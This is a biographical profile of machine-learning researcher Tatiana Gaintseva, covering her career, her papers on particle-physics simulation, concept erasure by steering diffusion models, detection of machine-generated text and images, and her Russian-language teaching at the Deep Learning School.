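# Tatiana Gaintseva: deep-learning researcher, teacher and author of DLStories

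## Education and career, from Moscow to London

Tatiana Gaintseva (Татьяна Гайнцева) is a machine-learning researcher who trained in Moscow and is now doing a doctorate at Queen Mary University of London. She studies what neural networks compute internally and how to use those computations to control their output, especially in image generators. Russian-speaking readers may know her better as a teacher. In 2018 she helped found the Deep Learning School (DLS), a free online school at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), and she writes DLStories, a Telegram channel on neural networks and AI.

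A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, adds further adjustable numbers, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. In symbols, a layer turns the list *h* into *f*(*Wh* + *b*). Training means running the network on many examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce them.

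The lists of numbers between a network's input and output are its representations, or activations. A face-recognition network may turn each photograph into 512 numbers, and its designers want two photographs of the same person to give similar lists. Training sets the network's weights, so nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. Researchers in interpretability try to find out what the numbers stand for and how they produce the network's behaviour.

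A diffusion model generates images. Its developers add random noise to real pictures and train a network to estimate that noise. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. The network computes new representations at every step, so a researcher can examine or change them at many points.

### Studies and posts

Most of the information about Gaintseva's career comes from her own homepage and two CVs. Queen Mary confirms her doctoral place and supervisors, and a 2020 journal article lists her affiliation with a Moscow laboratory. Her own account is the only source for what she did at companies and how well it worked. Several of her posts overlapped, according to the dates in her fuller CV.

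| Dates | Place and role |
|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | MIPT, bachelor's degree |
| April–August 2017 | Yandex, research intern |
| 2017–2019 | MIPT, master's degree |
| February 2018–September 2020 | LAMBDA laboratory, research assistant |
| September 2018 onwards | Deep Learning School, founding member |
| November 2018–July 2021 | GetRealPrice, AI researcher |
| January 2020–June 2021 | Huawei Russian Research Institute, AI researcher |
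| July 2021–June 2022 | Philips Innovation Labs, data and AI scientist |
| November 2022 onwards | Queen Mary University of London, doctorate |

She earned her bachelor's degree in applied mathematics with honours (magna cum laude). Her thesis was "Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning in Seq2Seq Machine Translation". A sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) network reads one string of symbols and writes another, as a translation program does. These networks are commonly trained to predict each next word of a reference translation. In reinforcement learning, the network instead produces a whole output and receives a score, or reward, for it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. "Multi-objective" means that training uses several scoring rules at once.

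Part of the thesis came from her internship at Yandex, the Russian search company. There she trained sequence-to-sequence models with rewards based on different quality measures, and combined models using ideas from Actor-Mimic, a method that trains one network to imitate several others. She reports that reinforcement learning could improve the models' quality.

For her master's degree she specialised in machine learning and data analysis and wrote on "Use of Domain Adaptation to expand the scope of Generative Models". Domain adaptation aims to make a model trained on one kind of data work on another, for example to make a system trained on studio portraits work on images from street cameras. She also completed the master's-level programme of the Yandex School of Data Analysis, but her two CVs give conflicting dates for it.

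Gaintseva mentions an internship at Google in an undated notice from her time at Philips, when she was looking for a doctoral position. Neither CV lists it. The internship was in site reliability engineering, which involves keeping large online services running, so it falls outside her research.

### Particle physics

The Laboratory for Methods of Big Data Analysis (LAMBDA) was founded in 2015 at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow. According to LAMBDA's *About the Laboratory*, its staff develop ways of building predictive models and adapt them to particular fields, for example to search for rare events in particle physics. Gaintseva applied generative models to high-energy physics there and built a pipeline for producing synthetic particle events. Two papers followed in 2020.

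The longer of them deals with the computing time needed to tune a simulator. Physicists adjust a simulator's settings until its collisions agree with real ones. They can measure the disagreement by training a second program, the discriminator, to tell real events from simulated ones. If it does no better than chance, the simulation matches. But a powerful discriminator needs many simulated events to train on, and a full simulation of one proton collision in the ATLAS detector at CERN takes several minutes on a single processor core.

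In *Adaptive divergence for rapid adversarial optimization* (2020), Borisyak, Gaintseva and Ustyuzhanin proposed starting with a weak discriminator and strengthening it only as the task gets harder. When the simulation's settings are far off, real and simulated events differ so much that a weak discriminator trained on few events can tell them apart. The comparison needs a powerful discriminator only when the settings are nearly right.

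The standard measure here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For real events *P* and simulated events *Q* it equals log 2 minus the lowest error (cross-entropy) that any discriminator can reach. Guessing gives an error of log 2 and hence a divergence of zero, while perfect separation gives the maximum, log 2. Let *D*<sub>α</sub> be the same quantity computed with a discriminator of limited strength α, where α runs from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the full-strength model. The adaptive divergence is then

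AD(*P*, *Q*) = inf { *D*<sub>α</sub>(*P*, *Q*) : *D*<sub>α</sub>(*P*, *Q*) ≥ (1 − α) log 2 }.

A discriminator's output counts only if it meets the condition on the right. Weak models must separate the events almost perfectly to meet it, but the required threshold falls to zero at full strength. In practice, the program strengthens the discriminator until it meets the condition, then uses the value found at that point.

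A weak discriminator used alone could miss a real difference. The paper contains a proof that the adaptive version is zero exactly when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero, so it avoids this error.

To test the adaptive measure, the three researchers generated "real" data with Pythia, a collision simulator used at CERN, at a known setting of 0.1365. An optimiser then searched for that value between 0.06 and 0.25. Over 100 repetitions, the adaptive measure brought the search about ten times closer to the true value than the standard one did with the same number of simulated events. In a second test, the optimiser had to find the position of a simplified detector along three axes, and the adaptive measure needed considerably fewer events than the standard one.

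These gains were measured on simplified versions of the real problem. Pythia alone produces an event in milliseconds, and Borisyak and colleagues call the first task a realistic toy example. They also left out the time spent training discriminators, which is fair only when the simulator is far slower than that training. The weak models can also distort the search. In one synthetic case they created a false low point where an optimiser that only moves downhill might get stuck.

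The other paper, "Autoencoders for Compression and Simulation in Particle Physics", had six authors and appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list.

Both papers date from Gaintseva's first attempt at a doctorate, at HSE. She writes in the notice from her time at Philips that she gave up the doctorate once she realised the research area did not interest her.

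### Contests and face recognition

During her studies Gaintseva also entered programming contests. She placed 19th in the finals of Google's Hash Code in Paris in April 2017, and that November she was on the team that won a Moscow hackathon with a service that mapped a city's mood from Twitter posts. Two later contests, organised by the face-recognition company VisionLabs, were closer to her research. Their initials, MCS, stand for Machines Can See, a computer-vision summit. VisionLabs was one of its founding organisers, according to the HSE Faculty of Computer Science's *Machines Can See*.

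MCS 2018 was a contest in adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that a person would hardly notice but that cause a network to make a mistake. *Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method* (Milton, 2018), by another entrant, describes the task. Contestants received five photographs of one person and five of another, and had to alter the first set so that a face-recognition network would mistake the first person for the second. The altered photographs had to score at least 0.95 for structural similarity to the originals, on an index where 1 means identical.

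The attack was difficult because the network was a black box, so contestants did not have its weights. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the output and change every pixel in the useful direction. Pictures that fool one network tend to fool others, so Milton trained a substitute network on a million face images from the organisers and used it to work out the changes. Milton's score of 1.404 was barely better than the organisers' baseline of 1.407 (lower was better), but it still placed 14th among 132 teams.

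Gaintseva's team came second, according to her CV and the team's code page, *This is a top2 winning solution for this adversarial competition*. The page lists four authors by their GitHub accounts, including atmyre (Gaintseva) and mortido. She presented the solution at the summit in June 2018 and at a Yandex event a month later.

MCS 2019 was about face recognition itself rather than attacks on it. Her team took third place, and she again gave a talk on their solution.

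At GetRealPrice, a company that tracks prices across online shops, she developed models that match products across shops' catalogues, and she managed a group of researchers for one project. By her account, the models earned the company substantial revenue. In January 2020 she began leading a face recognition group at Huawei's Russian research institute. She reports that the group improved the performance of a recognition pipeline by 2.5%, but does not say how performance was measured. She also managed a joint project with MIPT that applied domain adaptation, the technique from her master's thesis, to face recognition, and she reviewed the MIPT group's work.

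At Philips, she developed AI methods for the software in medical equipment and started a weekly reading club on new research in AI for medicine.

### The doctorate at Queen Mary

Gaintseva began her second doctorate in November 2022, on a studentship funded by the AI company DeepMind. Gregory Slabaugh has supervised it throughout. Her second supervisor was Martin Benning, according to her older CV, but Queen Mary now lists Ziquan Liu. Her thesis is titled "Semantic Control in Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models". Semantic control means changing the content of a diffusion model's pictures, such as an object or a style, by working with what the model's representations mean.

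In 2024–2025 she returned to Huawei as a research intern, this time at its Noah's Ark laboratory in London, where she worked with Ismail Elezi and Jiankang Deng. During her doctoral years she also published papers on topics other than image generators. One of them, on finding where a text changes from human-written to machine-generated, won an outstanding paper award in 2024.

Gaintseva does not appear to have finished her PhD yet. On her homepage, where the latest news item is dated 11 February 2026, she still calls herself a PhD student and does not mention submitting or defending her thesis. The other current position she lists is a teaching post at Nebius Academy in London.

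Gaintseva explains how she came to this subject in the Digital Environment Research Institute's *Ms Tatiana Gaintseva*, a question-and-answer profile on Queen Mary's website. Early in her career, she says, she was looking for a research topic that would hold her interest, and she began in computer vision, building models that learned better representations. While trying to get better results, she became curious about what went on inside the models, and she came to think that understanding it would give her "more targeted and justified ideas" for improving them. She also says she likes to take things apart and find patterns in how they work.

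She wrote this recollection after she had settled on the subject, but other parts of the record fit it. She had left the HSE doctorate because its topic did not interest her. Before starting at Queen Mary, she had also published two popular articles on the inner workings of networks, one on the assumptions built into a network's design and one on structured representations.

Her stated motive is largely practical. She wants findings about how models work to serve as a basis for better models and techniques, and she wants the methods themselves to be interpretable. When asked about the most intriguing puzzle her research had uncovered, she said that different models' representation spaces have different structures, and that simple changes to the representations can control a model's behaviour quite precisely.

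## Research on what models represent and how to control it

CASteer, short for cross-attention steering, is the fullest example of Gaintseva's work on controlling models through their representations. It keeps an image generator from producing a chosen object, style or kind of content, a task called concept erasure.

Diffusion models learn from huge collections of web images, so they can generate nudity, violence, copyrighted characters and imitations of living artists. Retraining a model on cleaned data is expensive, and users can often get around filters on the prompt or the finished image. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu et al., 2025) proposed changing the model's representations while it generates an image, without further training. Gaintseva is the first of eight authors, and ICLR accepted the paper in January 2026.

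### Subtracting a concept

A diffusion model divides a picture into patches and computes a representation for each one. The prompt influences the patches through cross-attention layers, which compare each patch with every word of the prompt and add to it a mixture of the words' information, weighted toward the best matches. With the prompt "a dog on a red sofa", the patches where the dog is forming get most of their information from "dog". The prompt affects the network only through these layers, so the team chose to edit their outputs.

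To find the direction that represents nudity, the team ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach", using the same random seed within each pair. They recorded the output of each cross-attention layer at each denoising step and averaged it over all patches and all pairs. Then they subtracted the average without the concept from the average with it. The girl and the beach are in both prompts, so they largely cancel, leaving a direction for nudity called the steering vector. The team used 210 pairs for nudity and 50 for a cartoon character such as Snoopy.

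Let *s* be the steering vector, scaled to length 1, and let *c* be the layer's output for one patch. The dot product *s*·*c* measures how much of the concept the patch contains. CASteer subtracts that amount, multiplied by a strength β:

*c*<sub>new</sub> = *c* − β(*s*·*c*)*s*.

Two-entry vectors are enough to show the effect, though real ones have hundreds of entries. Suppose *s* = (1, 0) and *c* = (3, 4), so that *s*·*c* = 3. With β = 1 the result is (0, 4), which no longer contains the concept. With β = 2 it is (−3, 4), which points away from the concept and keeps the original length of 5. The team used β = 2 in their main experiments because it preserves the length and leaves the part of the vector at right angles to *s* unchanged.

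Without clipping, steering with β = 2 would add the concept to a patch that already points away from it. For example, if *c* = (−2, 4), then *s*·*c* = −2 and the result is (2, 4). CASteer prevents this by clipping negative values of *s*·*c* to zero, so (−2, 4) stays unchanged. This is meant to limit the change to patches where the concept is present. In one check, the dot product with the Snoopy vector was high on the patches that formed Snoopy and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or a dog.

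Without clipping, the formula is multiplication by a fixed matrix, *I* − β*ss*<sup>T</sup>. If each layer uses one vector for every denoising step, a developer can build that matrix into the model's weights, and the edited model runs as fast as the original. The clipped version needs extra computation because it has to check each patch as the picture forms.

### How much it removes

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, though many don't explicitly mention inappropriate content. NudeNet, a program that detects bare body parts, found 646 in the original model's pictures. It found 7 after steering with clipping and 12 after steering without clipping. With SAeUron, the best earlier method, it found 18.

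The ranking depends on which body parts are counted. Feet, bellies and armpits make up more than half of the original model's 646 detections. Without them, the original model has 304, CASteer has 7 and SAeUron has 8, but an earlier method, AdvUnlearn, has 2. However, AdvUnlearn also makes pictures match everyday prompts less well. NudeNet also makes mistakes. *SACE* (2026), a paper on erasure in a different type of image generator, reports that NudeNet tends to mistake harmless parts of the body for nudity, and adds human judges for that reason.

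In a second test, the team tried to remove seven kinds of inappropriate content at once, using the average of the seven steering vectors. The share of pictures that automatic classifiers flagged fell from 48.9% to 25.58%, slightly below the 27.0% achieved with Receler, the best earlier method.

| Share of pictures flagged (%) | Original model | CASteer with clipping | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
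| Hate | 44.2 | 29.0 | 22.5 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 26.2 | 24.8 |
| Sexual | 60.2 | 20.7 | 25.5 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 34.0 | 34.8 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 17.6 | 21.3 |

CASteer's overall lead comes mostly from sexual content and illegal activity, and earlier methods do better on four of the seven categories. The classifiers still flag a quarter of the pictures, whereas nudity was removed almost completely.

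Steering against nudity did little harm to ordinary pictures. On captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the steered model had an FID of 13.02, compared with 14.04 for the original. FID measures how much a set of pictures differs statistically from a reference set (here real photographs), so lower is better. The score for how well pictures matched their captions fell slightly, from 31.34 to 31.09.

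To test steering on artists' styles, the team asked GPT-4o to name the artist being imitated. It identified Van Gogh in 95% of the original model's imitations and in 25% after steering, while its accuracy on four other famous artists fell from 95% to 86%. For the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, the identification rate fell from 80% to 5%, while the rate for other modern artists fell by only two percentage points.

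People judged a small part of the results. In one study, they compared pictures made with CASteer and with an earlier method, SPM, from prompts that hint at Mickey Mouse, such as "A mouse from Disneyland". They chose CASteer's picture as showing less of Mickey in 84% of 185 comparisons.

The method is weaker at leaving similar concepts unchanged. When the team erased Snoopy, pictures of Mickey Mouse also changed, with an FID of about 90 from the originals. Another method, DoCo, removed Snoopy almost as well, and the FID for Mickey Mouse was only 31. But DoCo isn't a general substitute, because in the nudity test it produced more detections than the unedited model.

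### Later tests and a theory of steering

Wu, Lu and colleagues studied this side effect in *RASteer* (2026). The directions for similar concepts overlap, so a patch showing a character that should stay can have a positive dot product with the vector for the character to be erased. In one measurement, CASteer's clipping rule allowed the edit on 65% of the outputs that should have stayed unchanged and prevented it on 21% of those that should have been edited. Clipping is therefore much less selective than the Snoopy example suggests.

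Their remedy needs a list of concepts to keep. It computes a steering vector for each concept and removes most of the part of *s* that overlaps with these vectors. It removes less where the overlap is large, so that the erasure still works. When they erased Snoopy, a classifier still recognised him in 35.0% of CASteer's pictures and 10.8% of RASteer's. Recognition of Mickey fell from 99.6% to 94.6% with CASteer but did not fall with RASteer.

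Wu and colleagues largely confirmed the original result on nudity. CASteer reduced detections from 612 to 24 and RASteer reduced them to 13, while every other earlier method they tested left at least 83. But SAeUron left 372 detections in their runs and 18 in the CASteer paper, so these rankings depend heavily on how each team sets up competing methods.

In *MidSteer*, a later mathematical analysis of steering, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that subtraction with β = 1 changes the representations least on average among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that remove every linear trace of a concept. The proof assumes that the representations have mean zero and the same, uncorrelated spread in every direction, which is generally not true of real ones.

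With β = 2, the default in CASteer, the same theory describes a reflection. The patch (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4), which keeps the information about the concept but reverses its sign. A reflection works in both directions, so trying to replace one concept with another can swap them. When the researchers used CASteer to turn horses into motorcycles, prompts for motorcycles began to produce horses, and the motorcycle score on those prompts fell from 70.7 to 52.9.

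MidSteer instead uses the smallest affine change that gives the horse representations the statistical relationship that the motorcycle representations already had. It turned horses into motorcycles about as well as CASteer, and the score on motorcycle prompts stayed at 70.7. The researchers also used it to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2, a language model. The model's toxicity score fell modestly, from 0.371 to 0.281. Plain steering at the same strength did not lower the score and badly damaged answers on unrelated subjects.

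It is unclear how well CASteer would work on newer image generators. Gaintseva's team designed it for models with cross-attention and did not test it on others. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 instead process text and image together in shared attention layers. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) applies steering vectors to both models and reports better erasure of nudity and celebrities than four other training-free methods, but CASteer is not one of the four.

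### Directions as a guide and as a detector

Before CASteer, Gaintseva had used a difference of averages to correct backlit photographs. In *RAVE*, a paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision, Gaintseva, Benning and Slabaugh (2024) used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and texts in one shared space. They subtracted CLIP's average representation of backlit photographs from its average for well-lit ones, which gave them a direction from backlit to well-lit. Then they trained a separate network to brighten pictures, and penalised it when its output did not lie as far along this direction as well-lit photographs do.

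CLIP-LIT, the method RAVE replaced, alternates between learning a pair of artificial prompts and training the brightening network. RAVE uses a fixed direction, so it doesn't need to alternate, and its training converged up to 25 times faster. When the training data contained a dark and a bright version of each scene, RAVE beat CLIP-LIT on all four quality measures. When the dark and bright photographs were unrelated, the results were mixed.

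CLIP represents words in the same space as images, so the researchers could help explain the loss of quality by looking up which words lay closest to the two ends of their direction. With matched scenes, the words nearest the dark end included "silhouette", "darkness" and "shadow". With unrelated photographs, they included "busan" and "beijing", while those nearest the bright end included "southafrica" and other words to do with nature. Many of the backlit photographs showed Chinese cities and many of the well-lit ones showed nature, so the direction had picked up the difference in subject as well as in light. The researchers built a second direction from those words. Subtracting the first direction's component along it, the same operation as CASteer with β = 1, restored most of the lost quality.

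The same kind of direction can also distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. In *Improving Interpretability and Robustness for the Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Gaintseva, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) subtracted CLIP's average representation of real images from its average representation of generated ones. They found that simple classifiers trained to tell the two apart learn nearly the same direction. Such classifiers do badly on images from generators absent from their training data. Removing the entries of CLIP's representation that hurt transfer between generators raised the average score on unfamiliar generators by up to 6%.

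### Where a machine takes over a text

Gaintseva had already worked on detecting machine-generated text. In *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT*, Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues (2023) studied documents that a person begins and a language model continues, whereas most detectors at the time judged a whole text as either human or machine. The paper won the 2024 award at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM).

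Each text in the RoFT collection has ten sentences. A person wrote the first one or more, and in most texts a model, usually from the GPT family, wrote the rest. A detector has to identify the first machine-written sentence. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on these texts, and its best version found the exact boundary in 49.64% of them and came within one sentence in 79.71%. People had found the exact boundary 22.62% of the time, but their task was harder because they saw one sentence at a time, had to decide before reading on, and scored nothing if they chose a boundary too early.

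Other detectors used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* words it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th word after seeing the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Machine text tends to be more predictable than human text, so a fall in perplexity can mark the boundary. The team fed a simple classifier with the average log-probability of the words in each sentence and how much it varied.

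Fine-tuned RoBERTa usually did better than perplexity detectors on familiar topics, but perplexity detectors did better when the researchers trained on three topics and tested on a fourth. With presidential speeches as the new topic, a RoBERTa detector's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 36.3%, while the best perplexity detector's fell from 52.5% to 52.0%. Both approaches did poorly on recipes, which often contain numbered lists and which RoBERTa tended to label as entirely machine-written. Stories caused false alarms for perplexity detectors because perplexity also rises at a plot twist and falls after it.

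The choice of model for measuring perplexity mattered more than the model's size. On texts that ChatGPT had continued, the small model Phi-1.5 reached 50.8%, while a LLaMA model about five times as large reached 41.5%. Kushnareva and colleagues suggest that Phi-1.5 did well because its training data included text from GPT-3.5.

These percentages are out of date, because the newest generator tested was GPT-3.5. Entrants in a 2024 contest at the SemEval workshop had a finer task, which was to find the exact word where the human text ends. Many real documents have no single boundary, since people edit machine text and add their own sentences.

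### One shared space for many models

In *Multi-way Representation Alignment* (2026), Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues take up the puzzle from Gaintseva's Queen Mary profile and look for a way to translate between different models' representation spaces. Gaintseva is the second of eight authors.

The researchers fit one map per model into a shared space, so ten models need ten maps. The usual approach fits a separate map for each ordered pair of models, which takes 90 maps, and going from the first model to the third through the second may give a different result from going directly. To translate between two models in the shared-space method, one applies the first model's map and then the second model's map in reverse. Each map is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so it preserves distances within a model's space. The program chooses the rotations so that matching items, such as a sentence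 and its translation, land close together. A small network then moves every item towards the average direction of its matches, with a penalty for moving it too far.

The main retrieval test used TED talks in ten languages, with a different model for each language. Given a sentence in one language, the system had to find its translation in another. It ranked the right sentence first in 50.3% of cases, against 43.0% with pairwise maps. Without the correction, the shared space reached only 43.3%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the correction. But the correction's average direction becomes unreliable if the models have too little in common, and Achara and colleagues then prefer the plain rotations.

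### CASteer as safety work

RAVE, the image detector and CASteer all rely on the idea that the difference between two averages gives a usable direction for a concept. The alignment paper is about the spaces that contain these directions. The work on mixed texts is less closely related because its perplexity detectors use a language model's output probabilities, but it shares a practical purpose with the image detector.

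Gaintseva and colleagues describe CASteer as AI safety work and sort earlier methods into "data-driven" and "model-driven" AI safety. They name explicit pictures, deepfakes, misinformation and the loss of trust in digital media as hazards, so safety here means limiting what people can produce with an image generator. They expect the method to help developers who cannot afford to retrain a model. They also warn that it could suppress truthful content, and that its variants for adding or switching concepts could put a real person's face into a picture without consent.

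## Teaching and explaining machine learning in Russian

DLS, the school Gaintseva helped found, belongs to MIPT's faculty of applied mathematics and computer science. It teaches neural networks from the basics to advanced work on images and language. Anyone in any country can enrol if they have an internet connection.

### How a DLS course runs

DLS explained the arrangements to new students in a set of slides, *Организационный вебинар (весна 2025)* ("Organisational webinar, spring 2025"). Every Saturday morning, a new block with a lecture, a seminar and homework opens on Stepik, an online course platform. Students watch the recordings on YouTube or VK Video and ask questions in Telegram chats with the teachers. They do the practical work in Google Colaboratory, where notebooks of text and Python code run on Google's computers, so they need only a computer that can play video and load a heavy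 website.

Depending on the task, students submit homework on Stepik, mark each other's work or send it to staff to check by hand. Some tasks are contests on data-science sites such as Kaggle. DLS halves the marks for work submitted more than two and a half weeks after the task opens, and gives none after three and a half weeks. About 60% of the points earns a third-degree diploma and about 75% a second-degree one. A first-degree diploma also requires a final project, for example on face recognition or on picking out objects in a photograph.

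The course has two parts. The first starts with linear models and decision trees, goes on to neural networks that classify pictures and locate objects in them, and ends with two older kinds of image generator. The second is mostly about language. It starts with representations of single words, then covers machine translation, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), and finally GPT and ChatGPT.

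The second part includes two topics that AI safety researchers also study. These are the interpretability of large language models, which is close to Gaintseva's own field, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model is then trained to score well with that network. Nina Konovalova presented the 2025 webinar, and her slides do not credit individual lectures, so it is unclear whether Gaintseva contributed to the lectures on either topic.

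Until autumn 2023, beginners could take a basic version of the first part, with extra lessons in Python and mathematics. DLS then kept only the advanced version. It now refers people who need preparation to the old recordings and to its team's free Stepik course, "ИИ Старт" ("AI Start"). In 2022 Gaintseva planned the teaching for this course and prepared some of the lectures. Her older CV lists it as the Open Machine Learning Course, with a link to the same Stepik page.

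The main courses are free, but since autumn 2023 students on the first part have been able to buy extra help. In spring 2025, a package with a private chat with teachers, six live webinars and two deadline extensions cost 6,590 roubles a semester. For 18,590 roubles, students got a third extension and a personal mentor. The school also asks for donations to pay for Stepik, homework checking and new teaching material.

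### Lecturer and methodologist

In her online CV, Gaintseva describes herself as a founding member, methodologist and lecturer of DLS. In Russian education, a methodologist plans a course's content, order and exercises. She says that since the school began, she has led the team that does this planning and prepares the lectures.

By her figures, DLS has over 4,000 learners a year and her own lectures have over 100,000 views. Both figures are the same in her two CVs, so at least one figure is probably out of date. She does not say how many learners finish, and free online courses commonly lose most of their students.

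She has combined lecturing with course design at several other places:

- Mathshub, 2020–2022, where she was the main methodologist and lecturer for the basics of computer vision
- Practicing Futures, where she designed several courses over three years and lectured on deep learning
- Moscow State University, from 2022, where she was a main methodologist and lecturer for a deep learning course

Gaintseva became a teaching assistant in 2019 at the Yandex School of Data Analysis, where she had been a student. She leads seminars on deep learning there and writes and marks homework. She reports on her homepage that she coached a team that won gold at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, but does not give the year or the country. She now teaches AI at Nebius Academy.

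In her profile for the Digital Environment Research Institute, she says that she loves "thinking about how to better explain things" and seeing her classes help people. She also finds that teaching helps her during her doctorate, because it gives her something else to be good at when experiments fail or journals and conferences reject a paper.

The two blogs she recommends there give some idea of her taste in explanations. She likes Lil'Log, Lilian Weng's blog on AI research, for its clarity and depth, and Jay Alammar's for explaining things with pictures.

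### Three popular articles

Gaintseva's article on inductive bias appeared in November 2021 on Habr, a Russian-language site for programmers. It covers what inductive bias is and which kinds occur in machine-learning algorithms generally and in neural networks.

A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some of the functions that fit its examples over others. It needs one because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples, and they disagree about new inputs. Linear regression has a strong inductive bias because it can only fit a straight line, or a flat surface if there are several inputs.

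Convolution, an operation common in networks for images, is a standard case. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of neighbouring pixels and uses the same weights at every position. For a single row of pixels *x* and a window of three, the output at position *i* is

*y*<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*x*<sub>*i*+1</sub>.

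Suppose the weights are (−1, 0, 1) and the row is 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, dark on the left and bright on the right. The outputs for the four inner pixels are 0, 9, 9, 0, so the layer responds only at the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the outputs become 0, 0, 9, 9. The same weights detect the edge in both positions, so the layer does not have to learn to recognize edges separately in each part of the picture.

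This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. It also needs far fewer weights. A fully connected layer, which links every input to every output, needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights to turn a 28 × 28 pixel picture into another grid of the same size, while a convolution with a 3 × 3 window needs nine. According to 1cademy, a collaborative learning site, a network can learn from fewer examples when such assumptions match the data, but may struggle to fit the data when they don't.

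An essay on handwritten digits, *what a convolution assumes* (2026), describes a way to measure how much the assumption about nearby pixels helps. The experimenter scrambles the pixels of every image in the same random way and trains the networks again. A fully connected network does almost as well as before. If *P* is the matrix that scrambles an image *x*, then

*Wx* = (*WP*<sup>T</sup>)(*Px*),

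so for any weights *W* that work on the originals there are rearranged weights that do exactly the same job on the scrambled images. A convolutional network has no such way out, because its small windows now contain unrelated pixels, and its accuracy falls further. The difference between the two falls shows how much the network had gained from the assumption.

Gaintseva's second Habr article, from September 2022, explains what structural representations are, why they are useful to neural networks and how to build them in. The term usually refers to representations whose parts correspond to parts of the input. For a picture of a red cube next to a blue ball, a separate list of numbers for each object makes clear which colour goes with which shape, whereas a single list for the whole picture can mix them up. Designing a network to keep separate lists is an inductive bias, so the subject follows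 on from the first article. Structural representations were also one of her research interests.

The face-recognition article came out in March 2021 on RBC Trends, part of a large Russian media company. Gaintseva was leading Huawei's face-recognition group at the time. She wrote about the technical steps and how people around the world use the technology.

A typical system first finds the face in a photograph, then turns and crops it to a standard position. A network computes a representation *a* of the result, which the system compares with a stored one, *b*, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

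similarity = (*a*·*b*) / (|*a*||*b*|).

The system accepts a match if the similarity is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold rejects more strangers but also more people the system should accept, so the best setting depends on what the system is for.

Gaintseva reports 18,000 views for the Habr article on inductive bias and 22,000 for the one on structural representations, up from 13,000 and 15,000 in her older CV. Her three talks on the VisionLabs contests each had between about 1,400 and 2,500 views. For the RBC article, she gives only the company's total audience of 34 million views a month, not the number of views for her piece.

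### DLStories and her views on AI

Gaintseva's homepage, CVs and Queen Mary profile do not mention DLStories, so they don't show when the channel was founded, how many people read it or what she writes there about AI safety.

She was also involved in a long podcast with Mikhail Burtsev, who worked on DeepPavlov, a project for building dialogue systems. The accompanying *Таймкоды и материалы к подкасту* ("Timecodes and materials for the podcast") gives her username, atmyre, as the contact for questions and corrections, but does not name the interviewer.

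The conversation lasted more than an hour and a half and covered DLS, the future of AI teaching in schools, the effect of AI on jobs, whether language models think (about two minutes) and the ethical problems of large models (nearly fourteen minutes). The list of topics does not include Gaintseva's views on them.

Asked in her profile for the Digital Environment Research Institute who had influenced her, Gaintseva named Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks. She admires them for pursuing their own ideas even when these are unpopular or have little to do with current trends such as generative AI. Hinton has warned that AI could escape human control, while LeCun has dismissed such fears, so her admiration for both does not show which of them she agrees with. She does not mention the risks of AI anywhere in the profile.
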